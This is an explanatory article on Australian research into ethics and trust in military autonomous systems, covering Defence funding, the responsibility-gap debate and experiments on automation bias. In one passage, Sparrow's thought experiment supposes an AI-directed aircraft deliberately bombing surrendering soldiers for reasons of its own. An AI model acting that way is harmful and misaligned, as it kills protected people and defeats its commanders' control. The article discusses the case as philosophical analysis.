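# Australian academic research on ethics and trust in military autonomous systems

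## The universities, the money and the basic terms

Australian academic research on ethics and trust in military autonomous systems is about how armed forces could lawfully and ethically use machines that act on their own, especially weapons, and have good reason to rely on them. Most of it dates from the late 2010s onwards. The Australian Department of Defence has paid for much of it, mainly through a research company in Brisbane. The work has centred on the University of New South Wales (UNSW), through its Canberra campus, and the University of Queensland. Over the same period, other Australian academics have campaigned for an international ban on weapons that choose their own targets. The best known are Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at UNSW in Sydney, and Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Melbourne.

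Jai Galliott, an ethicist at UNSW Canberra, once supported a ban on autonomous weapons. As he recounted in Computerworld's *Killer robot campaign defector to 'embed ethics' in autonomous weapons*, he signed an open letter for a ban and backed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, but changed his mind in 2015. He had decided that states would never agree to a ban and that an academic could do more good by working with the people who write the software. Mary Wareham of the Campaign called the research programme he went on to lead "doomed" because, in her view, it assumed that engineers can program ethics and the laws of war into machines. Walsh said he was "severely disappointed" in his own university. Galliott insisted that a human would remain the final moral and legal arbiter in war. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether a treaty is achievable and whether software can do any of the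 work of applying the law.

Both camps work in the same universities, probably partly because of how Australia organises defence research. In *Degrees of Defence*, written for the advocacy group SafeGround, Stanley (2025) reports that every public university in the country takes part in the Defence Science Partnerships programme, a standing framework with terms agreed in advance. An academic who objects to autonomous weapons therefore very likely works for a university that does research for Defence. The overlap is unusually close at UNSW, which employs Walsh and also educates the country's military officers.

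### Who does the work

UNSW Canberra is the university's campus at the Australian Defence Force Academy, where future navy, army and air force officers take degrees alongside their military training. Ethicists on the campus who write about military autonomous systems therefore teach many of the people who may later command them. UNSW's *The Australian Defence Force Academy (ADFA)* dates the partnership back more than half a century. The government renewed it in 2019 for another seven years, according to the Department of Defence's *Delivering world class education to the Australian Defence Force's future leaders* (2019). Civilian undergraduates can enrol only in engineering, according to *UNSW Canberra*, a guide from the university admissions centre UAC.

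Their research group has other ties to the military. UNSW describes the team as a mix of ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, cognitive scientists and engineers, many with security clearances, and lists the Australian and US defence departments among its partners. It also lists experience in "positively managing the media's coverage of trusted technologies" as a competitive advantage, although the group studies whether people ought to trust those technologies.

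Galliott's books include *Military Robots* (2016) and *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021), both listed in the Australian Army Research Centre's *Jai Galliott*. The other central figure at the campus is Deane-Peter Baker, a professor of ethics who wrote *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* (2022) and convened an international group that drew up guiding principles for autonomous weapons. UNSW's *Professor Deane-Peter Baker* also lists his seats on the expert panels for the Australian Defence Force's ethics and character doctrines. Since November 2023 he has directed the Military Ethics Research Lab and Innovation Network (MERLIN). Its emphasis is empirical, and the projects listed in UNSW's *MERLIN* include studies of how thermal imaging affects military ethical decisions and whether ethics education for soldiers works.

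The University of Queensland's law school did most of the legal research. Rain Liivoja, a legal scholar there, led the main research programme with Galliott. Kate Devitt and Damian Copeland, also at Queensland, wrote on how Australia governs military AI. Devitt also held a post at the Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre (the TAS centre), the Brisbane company that channelled Defence's money. Such double roles were common. In *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022) present a case study of Athena AI, a system that uses computer vision to support military decisions. They came from the TAS centre, the Queensland law school and the Athena AI company, so they knew the project closely, but their case study is not an independent assessment of it.

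Within government, the Defence Science and Technology Group (DST Group), the department's research arm, and Plan Jericho, an air force innovation team, mainly brought people together. With the TAS centre, they supported a 2019 workshop on ethical AI that drew over 100 people from Defence, industry, universities and elsewhere. It led to a technical report, also titled *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, which the Department of Defence (2021) presented as a starting point for possible policy and doctrine. *Ethical AI for Defence* (2019), an attendee's article in The Strategist, described the general view as being that the ethical issues were "significant but manageable", and called this unsurprising given the sponsors. Participants also broadly agreed that they were discussing narrow AI, software optimised for one particular problem, and that anything more general was a long way off. The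 workshop took place before general-purpose language models came into wide use.

The Australian National University has had a smaller part. In 2017 Defence listed it as a participant in one of the TAS centre's first three projects, an aerospace project under Lockheed Martin Australia. A later Queensland Government summary lists eleven universities as key participants in the centre, but not the ANU. ANU researchers have since been more visible in the ethics discussion. In October 2025 they joined colleagues from UNSW Canberra and Charles Sturt University at a military ethics workshop hosted by Defence's Centre for Defence Leadership and Ethics. The Forge, a Defence website, described the workshop in March 2026.

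### What Defence paid for

On 18 December 2017 the minister for defence industry, Christopher Pyne, announced the formation of the TAS centre with A$50 million over seven years. The Department of Defence's *First Defence Cooperative Research Centre Formed* (2017) lists the founding members: the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Australia, the technology firm DefendTex, RMIT University, and DST Group on behalf of Defence. The centre formally launched at an international robotics conference in Brisbane on 23 May 2018 (Department of Defence 2018).

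GrantConnect's *Grant Award View* (2020), an entry in the federal government's register of grants, lists $55 million instead. This figure, corrected from an original $50 million, includes the 10 per cent goods and services tax, which accounts exactly for the difference. Defence awarded the grant through a closed, non-competitive process, and it ran from 26 March 2018 to 30 June 2024.

Ethics was always secondary in the centre's work. Under the rules in the Defence Science and Technology Group's *Defence Cooperative Research Centre Program*, companies were to lead every project, universities would contribute research, and the company would generally own the resulting intellectual property. Defence kept a free licence to use it for research. The first three projects went to Thales Australia (maritime), BAE Systems (land) and Lockheed Martin (air). The Queensland government matched the federal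 $50 million with cash and in-kind support, and the centre set up its headquarters in the state.

Galliott and Liivoja's Programme on the Ethics and Law of Trusted Autonomous Systems was the centre's main investment in ethics and law. When it began, the University of Queensland's *Ethics meet machines in Australian-first* (2019) described a five-year, $9 million study and claimed that no country had invested more in understanding the social side of military robotics. The researchers planned to survey Defence personnel about what they expected from autonomous machines, have ethicists and lawyers work alongside programmers while systems were being designed, and set up an advisory board that organisations could consult. They also wanted to study uses of AI that might make weapons safer, such as software that recognises an ambulance or a hospital and alerts the soldier. The programme ran from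 January 2019 to June 2024, according to the University of Queensland's *Programme on the Ethics and Law of Trusted Autonomous Systems*, and ended in the same month as the centre's federal grant.

Reports give the cost of the ethics and law programme as $9 million, or as a little over $5 million from Defence. The figures are compatible, because Computerworld reported that the two universities were contributing $3.5 million between them, which leaves $5.5 million of the total. Computerworld did not say how much of the universities' share was cash and how much was staff time, so the money available for new research may have been well short of $9 million. On these figures, the programme received about a tenth of the $50 million that Defence gave the centre.

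Galliott also received money directly from the department. A second GrantConnect *Grant Award View* (2020) records $610,277.97 from the Strategic Policy Grants Program, this time awarded through open competition, for a project on cultural attitudes to autonomy and the "ethico-legal deployment" of human-machine teams in the Indo-Pacific. It ran from June 2020 to May 2024, five months longer than first planned.

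The TAS centre seems to have closed, though the exact date is unclear. Near the end of its grant, its chief executive, Glen Schafer, told Defence Connect in a promotional article that it had delivered 23 projects and two "common-good activities", and that federal money had funded six of the projects and one of the activities (presumably the ethics and law programme). He hoped then that the centre could keep some role. It left behind a website of guidance for operators of uncrewed systems, a toolkit for responsible AI in defence and a code of practice for autonomous vessels. At some point its company dropped "Defence CRC" from its name, as Queensland Government's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Limited (TAS)* shows. Powell, in *Australia invests billions in AI ‘killer drones’ while resisting global ban*, calls the centre "since disbanded" and places Schafer at a robotics software company. Stanley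 still listed it as an active channel for public money in April 2025, but relied on the centre's own website. Powell's account fits better with the end of the grant.

No Australian programme of comparable size has clearly replaced it. According to Stanley, Defence's newer innovation agency, the Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator, began in July 2023 with $748 million for its first four years, to get new capabilities into service quickly. One of its programmes, worth $60 million over three years, added three contracts in August 2025, for information warfare and quantum technologies according to the Department of Defence's *Defence backs local next generation innovation* (2025). UNSW and the University of Adelaide lead another scheme, Defence Trailblazer, which aims to turn university research into defence products. The clearest successor to the TAS money for ethics research is a contract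 from the US defence research agency DARPA, announced by UNSW (2025), for Baker's team to develop ways of measuring whether autonomous systems are ready for ethically difficult situations. Any list of funders is provisional because, as Stanley points out, Australia has no central public database of defence research funding.

The whole $9 million ethics programme comes to roughly a quarter of one per cent of Australia's planned spending on two autonomous machines. Powell puts that spending at $1.7 billion for the Ghost Shark underwater drone and more than $2 billion for the Ghost Bat aircraft.

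### Degrees of autonomy and the rules of attack

"Trusted autonomy", the phrase in the centre's name, refers to machines that act on their own and that people have good reason to rely on. Autonomy is a matter of degree, and a single armed drone can have more or less of it.

In the first case, a drone only navigates itself. A person gives it a destination, and the software handles the route, the wind and the obstacles. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2022) describes a test flight in February 2021 in which Australia's Loyal Wingman aircraft did something like this, following a pre-programmed route under remote supervision. In the second case, the drone also has a camera and software that proposes targets. The software marks people and vehicles that it classifies as hostile, and an operator looks at the image and decides whether to fire. In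 the third case, the operator sets a search area and a type of target, then launches the drone, which finds something that matches and attacks it without further input.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses much the same wording, which Stanley quotes. States have not yet agreed on a definition, but this one has the advantage that it depends only on whether a person or the machine picks the particular target. An advanced aircraft that flies itself and carries missiles falls outside the definition if it waits for a person to choose each target, while a crude gun that fires at whatever comes near falls inside it. Computerworld reports that navies, including Australia's, have used highly automated guns of roughly that kind for some years. A ban that used this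 definition without exceptions could therefore cover equipment already in service.

The distinction between a person choosing the target and a machine choosing it is clearer on paper than in use. Galliott gave the example of a tank whose computer vision picks out a "person with weapon" and aims the gun. The screen could show a confidence percentage or just a green box, and the choice matters because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. An operator who approves every box within a second is still formally choosing the target, but the result may differ little from that of a drone that attacks unprompted.

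International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs attacks with any of these machines. Three of its rules, all contained in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), come up constantly in the Australian work.

- Distinction: attackers must direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilian objects or at civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting.
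- Proportionality: an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm to expect from it would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.
- Precautions in attack: those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and to keep civilian harm to a minimum, and must call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive.

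These rules require different things of a drone. Distinction is partly a problem of recognition. A camera with good software may well tell a tank from an ambulance, but whether a man with a rifle is fighting, guarding livestock or trying to surrender is much harder to tell, since that depends on what he is doing and why. Proportionality requires a judgement about military advantage, which no sensor on the drone can measure because it depends on the commander's plan and on what else is happening in the battle. Precautions are difficult because circumstances can change after launch. A commander may check the search area beforehand, but if a bus pulls up beside the target twenty minutes later, either the drone's software has to detect the change and break off the attack, or someone has to be watching and able to stop it.

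## The moral argument over weapons that choose their own targets

When soldiers break the rules of war, an army or a court can usually find someone to put on trial. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argued that this will not be true of sufficiently autonomous weapons, and that it is wrong to use such a weapon if nobody can fairly be held responsible for the wrongs it causes. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine causes a wrongful outcome and no person can fairly bear responsibility for it. Andreas Matthias had used the phrase in 2004, in an article about machines that learn.

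### Sparrow's argument from responsibility

Sparrow argues within just war theory, the tradition of thought about when it can be right to go to war and to kill in war.

1. Fighting justly requires that someone can bear moral and legal responsibility for the deaths a weapon causes.
2. If an autonomous weapon does something that would normally count as a war crime, the candidates are the people who designed and programmed it, the officer who ordered its use, and the machine itself.
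3. None of them can fairly bear the responsibility.
4. It is therefore wrong to use the weapon.

Sparrow supports the first premise partly by appeal to respect. He thinks the least we owe an enemy is that someone accepts responsibility for the decision to kill him, and that the dead man's relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. He also appeals to consequences, since war crimes can't be prosecuted if nobody can identify the people responsible. The premise allows for accidents, which happen in every war. Sparrow objects only to weapons for which it is typically impossible to find a responsible person. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines, since nobody decides which passer-by they kill.

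In Sparrow's test case, an aircraft directed by a sophisticated AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly shown that they want to surrender. He stipulates that the machine knew the situation and acted for reasons, not because of a targeting error or confused orders. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or it wanted to frighten other troops.

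Sparrow has in mind machines that act on something like beliefs and desires of their own and revise them as they learn, so that their behaviour becomes hard to predict. This is a much stronger kind of autonomy than the usual definition of an autonomous weapon requires. He has no special objection to the fire-and-forget missiles of 2007, which he treats like any other long-range weapon.

The programmers of an autonomous weapon are to blame if they were negligent, but they may not have been. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the buyer takes on the risk. A weapon that learns from experience may also do things that its programmers could not predict or control. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

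Armed forces generally prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders a barrage knows that some shells may land off target and accepts that risk. Sparrow thinks this is fair for a weapon that is merely unreliable. But autonomous weapons are promoted as better at hitting the right target, and unlike artillery, they choose the target themselves. The officer's orders influence that choice without determining it. Sparrow argues that beyond some level of autonomy, punishing the officer for the weapon's choice is unfair.

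Sparrow argues that a machine can be held responsible only if it can be punished, and punished only if it can suffer. An army could lock up or destroy a robot, but this would not be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that could make people feel sympathy, or remorse if it turned out to be innocent. He believes that machines will never meet this condition. If one did, it would be a moral person, and sending it to war would defeat the purpose of sparing soldiers' lives. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes this part of the argument, but few of Sparrow's other critics rely on holding the machine itself responsible.

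Sparrow argues that a machine could be autonomous enough to clear its commander of blame and still not be guilty itself. He compares it to a child soldier. Children make real decisions, so the adults who send them into battle do not fully control them, but children do not understand the moral significance of killing well enough to deserve punishment.

Sparrow acknowledges that an army could still decide to blame the commander in every case. Finally, he argues that the army would then be choosing between two injustices, either letting nobody answer for the victims' deaths or punishing an officer for something outside the officer's control. Requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the dilemma for a time, but he expected faster combat and vulnerable radio links to push armies towards removing that person.

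### Whether people can take the responsibility

Most replies try to show that some person or group can fairly bear the responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every action in a war. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a sufficiently senior person accepts the blame in advance for whatever the machine does.

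Consent weakens the complaint that punishing the officer is unfair, provided that the officer was free to refuse. A colonel whose promotion depends on consenting may not be. Consent does less for the relatives of the dead. The officer can tell them why the army sent the aircraft, but not why the aircraft bombed men who were surrendering, because no person made that decision.

Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that in almost all cases some human decides to deploy the weapon and is plainly responsible for that decision and everything that follows from it. This seems right for a drone that behaves much as its operator expects. It is harder to accept if the machine does something the operator had no reason to foresee, which is the case Sparrow describes.

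Galliott's answer relies on a different sense of responsibility. In *Responsibility and War Machines*, Galliott (2015) begins with the usual conditions for blame: a person must act freely, know the relevant facts and be able to do otherwise. He accepts that unmanned weapons make these conditions harder to meet. He proposes a "forward-looking and functional" responsibility that covers institutions as well as individuals, always including the people who build and launch the machines. According to a review by McFarland (2017), Galliott's book *Military Robots* bases this responsibility on the capacity to foresee and prevent harm. McFarland, then a doctoral researcher in law at Melbourne, was unsure about a passage in which Galliott appears to let machines bear some of the responsibility.

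Galliott later applied the idea to weapon makers. In *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge, 2021), he argued that designers keep some responsibility when their weapon kills innocent people, even if it has gone out of control, because they knew such failures were possible. This contradicts Sparrow's view that a clear warning passes the responsibility on to the buyer. Galliott thinks manufacturers are in the best position to anticipate harm and should do so before a less reputable firm takes up the work. Since firms sometimes put profit before morality, he wants governments to share the duty, perhaps through stronger legal reviews of new weapons. He also said machines were unlikely to be morally responsible for anything in the near term.

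Galliott's scheme is sensible advice for preventing a massacre, but Sparrow asks who is to blame after one. The philosopher Himmelreich distinguishes two senses of responsibility. Backward-looking responsibility permits other people to react to someone, for instance with blame, because of what that person did. Forward-looking responsibility consists of obligations such as managing risks. A company, an army and a government could all meet their obligations and the aircraft could still bomb the surrendering column. Galliott's scheme would not eliminate such cases, but it would probably make them rarer, because with more duties in place, more disasters would involve somebody's neglect.

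John Forge, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, agreed with Galliott that designers are responsible but drew the opposite conclusion. He thinks it is wrong to design weapons at all, because armies can copy a design for decades and use it in wars its designer never imagined. The Soviet Union had good reason to build T-34 tanks to fight Nazi Germany, but tanks of the same design helped suppress the East German uprising of 1953. In Forge's view, finding someone responsible for an autonomous weapon does nothing to make the weapon acceptable.

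### Whether the gap is new

Other writers argue that responsibility in war is already shared and uncertain, so machines add little new. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, points to the military chain of command, which already distributes responsibility among people of different ranks. Schieman also treats war as a collective activity, but is alarmed that many of us could come to share the blame for wrongful killing by machines that act on our behalf.

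*Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, argues that targeting mistakes are likely to come from a chain of errors by both people and machines. It proposes seeking accountability for the errors of the whole system instead of sorting them into human and machine errors. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, keeps responsibility with human commanders and warns that AI could insulate them from the moral weight of their decisions.

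Large organisations are a better comparison for autonomous weapons than conscripts are. Conscripts may be frightened, badly trained and hard to predict, and armies use them anyway, but a court can try a conscript who shoots prisoners, so there is no responsibility gap. Large organisations sometimes cause deaths for which no individual is clearly to blame. This shows that responsibility gaps are not peculiar to machines, but not that they are acceptable. If ten people each made a small contribution to a massacre that none of them could have foreseen, dividing the responsibility among them may leave no one who deserves serious punishment.

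How often this would happen matters to Sparrow's argument, because he condemns only weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. A weapon would pass his test if investigators could nearly always trace its unlawful attacks to a careless designer or a reckless commander.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* also raises a more basic objection to *Killer Robots*, contending that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle and that Sparrow's argument rests on an incoherent assumption. The most likely weak point is the idea that a machine could really make decisions without being responsible for them. Child soldiers suggest that this idea is at least coherent, though it is unclear whether any weapon will ever fit it.

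Sparrow has since become more cautious. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) suspected that the argument from responsibility depends on a demanding notion of autonomy, and granted that some of the autonomous weapons then in early development would probably have no agency at all. A commander who used one of those would be acting through it. On this view, a drone that searches a set area for a set type of target may create no responsibility gap. Philosophers still disagree about the gap. Oimann (2023) mapped the literature and found some writers who think it has a solution and others who think it cannot have one.

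### Whether accurate machines would save lives

Even if a responsibility gap exists, it might be acceptable if autonomous weapons reduce civilian deaths. Baker holds that they may save lives on the battlefield, according to UNSW's *Should we ban killer robots* (2022). Galliott argues from the duties of the state. As McFarland summarises the argument, citizens entrust their security to the state, so its armed forces ought to use unmanned systems wherever these protect people more effectively or with fewer deaths or less expense. McFarland objects that Galliott does not answer the many critics of the social contract theory behind this argument. In the abstract of his doctoral thesis, *Military robots* (2014), Galliott also warns that robotics systematically shifts risk onto others, including non-combatants, and suggests that robots may need a much more limited combat role than people often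 assume.

The best-known advocate of the accuracy argument is the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, and Sparrow's 2016 paper is largely a debate with him. Arkin expects future machines to have better sensors than soldiers, combine information faster, and not act out of fear or anger. An army can also risk losing a machine by having it wait and look again, where a soldier might fire first. Arkin supports the comparison with evidence about the attitudes and conduct of American soldiers in Iraq, and Sparrow accepts that this evidence shows humans behave quite badly in war.

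Although Sparrow campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, he concedes to Arkin that machines may be able to identify targets very reliably in some settings, perhaps more reliably than people. Anti-submarine warfare involves few civilians, for instance, and tanks have distinctive shapes and heat signatures. He therefore rejects the claim that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate.

Sparrow is much more sceptical about using these weapons against insurgents or infantry in cities. The software would have to work out whether an armed man is a fighter, and tell a rifle from a folded umbrella and an unconscious soldier from one lying in ambush. He found it difficult to imagine a computer making some of these judgements without human-level general intelligence. He made that assessment in 2016, before general-purpose language models, and it needs retesting.

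Sparrow and Arkin also disagree about the standard a machine should meet. Arkin asks only that it do better than human soldiers. Sparrow suggests that the standard may be perfection when innocent lives are at stake. A soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot defend himself by pointing out that others kill three. He argues that people can always refrain from such killings, so we may demand that they do, even though they often fail.

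This reply seems only partly successful. Sparrow's soldier kills deliberately or negligently, whereas a machine that misreads a sensor does neither. The commander might be negligent in using the machine, but that depends on the alternatives. If the only other option is to send troops who would kill more civilians, the legal duty to take precautions seems to favour using the machine. Sparrow would say that this treats the number of civilian deaths as the only thing that matters, and in his second argument he tries to identify something else that matters.

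### Sparrow's argument from respect

*Robots and respect* starts from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel's claim that whatever we intentionally do to another person, even in war, we must direct at him as a person. On this view, a soldier may kill an enemy but must recognise him as a human being who might have had a right not to be attacked. Sparrow calls this an interpersonal relationship. If a machine picks the target, the relationship seems to be missing, because in a sense nobody decides whether that particular person should live or die.

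Greater accuracy does not answer Sparrow's objection, which is about how an army treats the people it means to kill. Even if a weapon killed only enemy soldiers whom the law allows an army to attack, those soldiers would still die without anyone having considered them as people.

Sparrow admits that the strongest form of the argument is flawed because it treats the robot as the killer. Unless machines become moral agents, we could just as well regard the robot as a tool, and the relationship would then be between the officer who launches it and the people it kills. The officer does not know who they will be, but neither does someone who launches a cruise missile at coordinates a thousand kilometres away.

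Sparrow therefore defends a weaker version of the argument, in which what counts as respectful treatment depends partly on shared social understandings. Mutilating a corpse does the dead person no further injury, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill, and argues that sending a machine to kill people expresses a similar contempt. He thinks this is enough to justify an international ban on autonomous weapons as evil in themselves.

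A response in the same journal, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), denies any real moral difference between autonomous weapons and the weapons that armies already accept. It adds that if sending soldiers would be permissible and sending machines would kill fewer civilians, sending the machines is consistent with respect. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* sides more with Sparrow. It argues that if it is wrong to treat people as mere means, it also seems wrong to let a mere means decide how to treat them. It also argues that a human can choose mercy where killing would be permissible. Sparrow returned to the subject in *Robots and Respect Revisited*, whose subtitle widens it from weapon systems to "autonomous military operations".

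The weaker version of the argument has two problems. First, an army gives up very little by not mutilating corpses, but refusing a more accurate weapon may lead to civilian deaths. It is not obvious that civilians should face that risk so that their side's enemies die more respectfully. Second, the argument depends on public attitudes staying as they are. If people became used to autonomous weapons, using them would no longer express the same contempt, at least on Sparrow's account of where that meaning comes from.

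### Baker's comparison with mercenaries and dogs

In *Should We Ban Killer Robots?*, Baker (2022) opposes a ban. The book draws on his work from 2017 to 2019 with a research network that gave guidance to national delegations at the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Baker compares these weapons with mercenaries and with animals used in war, rather than with the robots of science fiction. This method is strong because it tests each objection against fighters and weapons that already exist.

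A common complaint about robots is that they cannot kill for the right reasons. Mercenaries are a useful comparison because they fight for money. Many people find this distasteful, but a mercenary who attacks only lawful targets does not wrong them merely by doing it for pay. If bad motives do not make an attack wrong, it is hard to see why having no motives would.

Attack dogs bear more directly on Sparrow's first argument. A dog picks out a person to bite, nobody can predict its behaviour completely, and it cannot be guilty of a crime. Like Sparrow's child soldier, it is therefore more than a tool but less than a moral agent. Yet we usually hold someone responsible for what it does, either the handler or whoever decided to use a badly trained animal. The dog may even be the better comparison, because using child soldiers is wrong mainly for what it does to the children, and using a machine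 involves no such wrong.

However, a dog's handler is usually close enough to call it off, and one dog can do only limited damage. An aircraft that operates for hours without a radio link could kill dozens of people before anyone noticed. The comparison with dogs therefore best supports the case for weapons under close supervision, and offers rather little support for the weapons that worry Sparrow.

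The same method raises doubts about the objection from respect, since being killed by a dog or a stranger's missile is hardly more dignified than being killed by a robot. Sparrow anticipated a similar point when discussing mines, and replied that the comparison might simply make people more uncomfortable with the older weapons. Baker also seems to have thought the immediate stakes were modest, since he expected when the book came out that robots would play little more than a supplementary role in war "for some time to come", according to AuManufacturing's *UNSW Canberra researcher looks at the ethics of killer robots*.

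### What evidence about machines could settle

The International Committee of the Red Cross divides objections to autonomous weapons into those that depend on the limits of the technology and those that do not, according to *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018). The division is helpful, although some of the arguments above belong to both groups.

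Trials could show whether a machine can tell a warship from a merchant vessel, or recognise a wounded soldier, and how its error rate compares with that of people in the same conditions. This would settle much of the factual dispute between Arkin and his critics, though results from a test range might not carry over to an enemy who is trying to deceive the sensors. Investigators could also narrow the dispute about responsibility by studying how predictable a weapon's behaviour is to the officer who launches it, and how often they can trace its mistakes to someone's negligence. Sparrow's weaker argument from respect depends on facts about public opinion.

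No trial could establish whether someone must be answerable for each death in war, whether an officer who volunteers for blame deserves it, or whether a machine must be perfect or merely better than a soldier. If a weapon proved to kill half as many civilians as infantry would in the same streets, Arkin would probably consider its use ethically justified. Sparrow could accept those figures and still object, and the argument would then be about how many civilian lives an army may give up to keep a human behind each decision to kill.

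## What trust in a military machine means and how it is measured

A weapon that identifies targets more accurately than soldiers do will save lives only if the people using it know when to rely on it. Researchers who study this distinguish trust, trustworthiness and reliance, which are often confused in everyday speech. Trust is an attitude, the operator's expectation that the machine will do its job. Trustworthiness is roughly whether the machine deserves that expectation. Reliance is what the operator does, such as accepting a target the machine proposes.

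Trust in a machine can differ from reliance on it. An operator may distrust a target-recognition system but follow it because they have four seconds left to decide. Another may trust the same system but still check its output because a mistake would kill someone. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) note that the risk of a decision and the operator's own skill also affect reliance. Researchers therefore cannot measure trust by counting how often soldiers accept a machine's advice, or tell from a questionnaire about trust what soldiers would do.

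Some people may accept a military machine because they trust the military, even though they know almost nothing about the machine. Devitt and Copeland cite a 2020 survey of over 2,500 Australians. Respondents had low trust in AI systems, but they trusted research institutions and defence organisations most to use them.

### Calibrated trust and automation bias

Calibrated trust means relying on a machine as much as its reliability in the situation warrants. The term covers behaviour as well as attitude. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers work with robots, treats calibrated trust as a key outcome for the field. Reliance can go wrong through misuse, which is accepting incorrect advice, or disuse, which is rejecting correct advice. Automation bias leads to misuse because errors go unchecked.

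Suppose a program classifies vehicles as hostile or harmless and marks half of its answers as confident. The confident answers are right 90% of the time, and the rest are right 60% of the time. An operator working alone is right 80% of the time on both halves.

| What the operator does | Confident half | Other half | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the machine's answer | 90% | 60% | 75% |
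| Never accepts it | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Accepts only confident answers | 90% | 80% | 85% |

An operator with complete automation bias does worse than one with no machine. Knowing the machine's average record would not help much, because an operator who learned that it was right 75% of the time would sensibly ignore it and miss the five-point gain from using it selectively.

One of the two assumptions behind the 85% is that the operator judges the doubtful cases afresh. If there are only two possible answers and the operator instead picks the opposite of the machine's answer in every doubtful case, the operator will be right on only 40% of those cases and 65% overall, which is worse than accepting all of the machine's answers.

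The other assumption is that the operator remains accurate in cases where the machine does not. Smoke or camouflage could easily mislead both. Suppose an operator is right on 95% of the machine's confident cases and 65% of the others. The operator's average is still 80%, but accepting the machine's confident answers would now lower overall accuracy to 77.5%. Calibrated trust therefore requires people to know their own weaknesses as well as the machine's.

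### Experiments on advice from machines

In an experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues at the University of Western Australia and Curtin University, 131 undergraduates with an average age of 20 tried to choose the best uninhabited vehicle for each of 200 missions. A decision aid that was right 75% of the time made a recommendation for each mission, and the student either accepted it or chose the alternative. About half the students also saw each recommendation labelled "somewhat" or "highly" confident.

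These confidence labels made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust. When the labels showed lower confidence, the students rejected more of the aid's wrong advice but also more of its correct advice, which probably explains why there was no net gain. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a similar problem in a 2006 study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw the system's confidence were less prone to automation bias, but they commonly disagreed with every low-confidence recommendation, including the correct ones.

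The experiment also varied transparency, meaning how much of the aid's reasoning the students could see. For half the missions, the screen showed only how the aid weighed each vehicle's capabilities. For the other half, it also showed which environmental factors the aid had taken into account and their predicted effects on each plan. With the extra information, students used the advice more accurately, decided faster, found the work easier and trusted the aid more.

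That result is less reassuring for weapons, because a single accuracy score counts all mistakes equally. An operator who rejects a correct identification may lose an opportunity to attack, but one who accepts a wrong identification may kill civilians. In two earlier experiments by members of the same team, greater transparency also made people more likely to agree with the aid in general, so most of the improvement came from accepting correct advice. In another study, transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice.

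In *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*, Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass had 32 people supervise a swarm of drones that searched for objects and recommended whether to collect them. They varied how reliable the recommendations were. People trusted a more reliable swarm more and relied on it more, and the statistical analysis indicated that reliability increased reliance at least partly by increasing trust. When the swarm was more reliable, people accepted more of its correct recommendations but rejected fewer of its wrong ones.

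Despite this, the better machine can still be safer. If an aid improves from 80% to 95% accuracy, it makes 5 errors in every hundred cases instead of 20. Even if the operator used to catch half the errors and now catches none, the number that go uncorrected falls from 10 to 5. But the operator is no longer a safeguard, so an army would be wrong to count on human checking.

Trust in a swarm is harder to calibrate because the operator has to judge many machines at once. *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* reports an online experiment in which people were less willing to rely on a swarm as more of its members degraded, even after controlling for how many targets the swarm found. That may be reasonable, since a swarm that is losing drones could be about to fail. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes a "pull-down effect", in which one unreliable drone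 reduced pilots' trust in the whole system, though experienced pilots could tell the reliable drones from the unreliable ones.

How a robot swarm moves seems to affect trust less than how well it performs. *Towards understanding the impact of swarm motion on human trust* reports 20 trials in which people used a cloakroom staffed by a robot swarm that moved either in a grid or more organically. Performance and reliability were the main influences on trust, while the style of movement affected how predictable the swarm seemed. Results from a cloakroom may not apply to a battlefield, and 20 trials are too few to rule out a modest effect of movement on trust.

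Most of these studies measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by the choices participants make. The cloakroom study added eye-tracking. *Extracting Human Levels of Trust in Human–Swarm Interaction Using EEG Signals* used recordings of electrical activity in the brains of people watching swarms, and found patterns that software could use to distinguish levels of trust. Such a measure might eventually track an operator's trust from minute to minute without interrupting the work. It would not show whether the trust was calibrated, because that depends on how often the machine is wrong.

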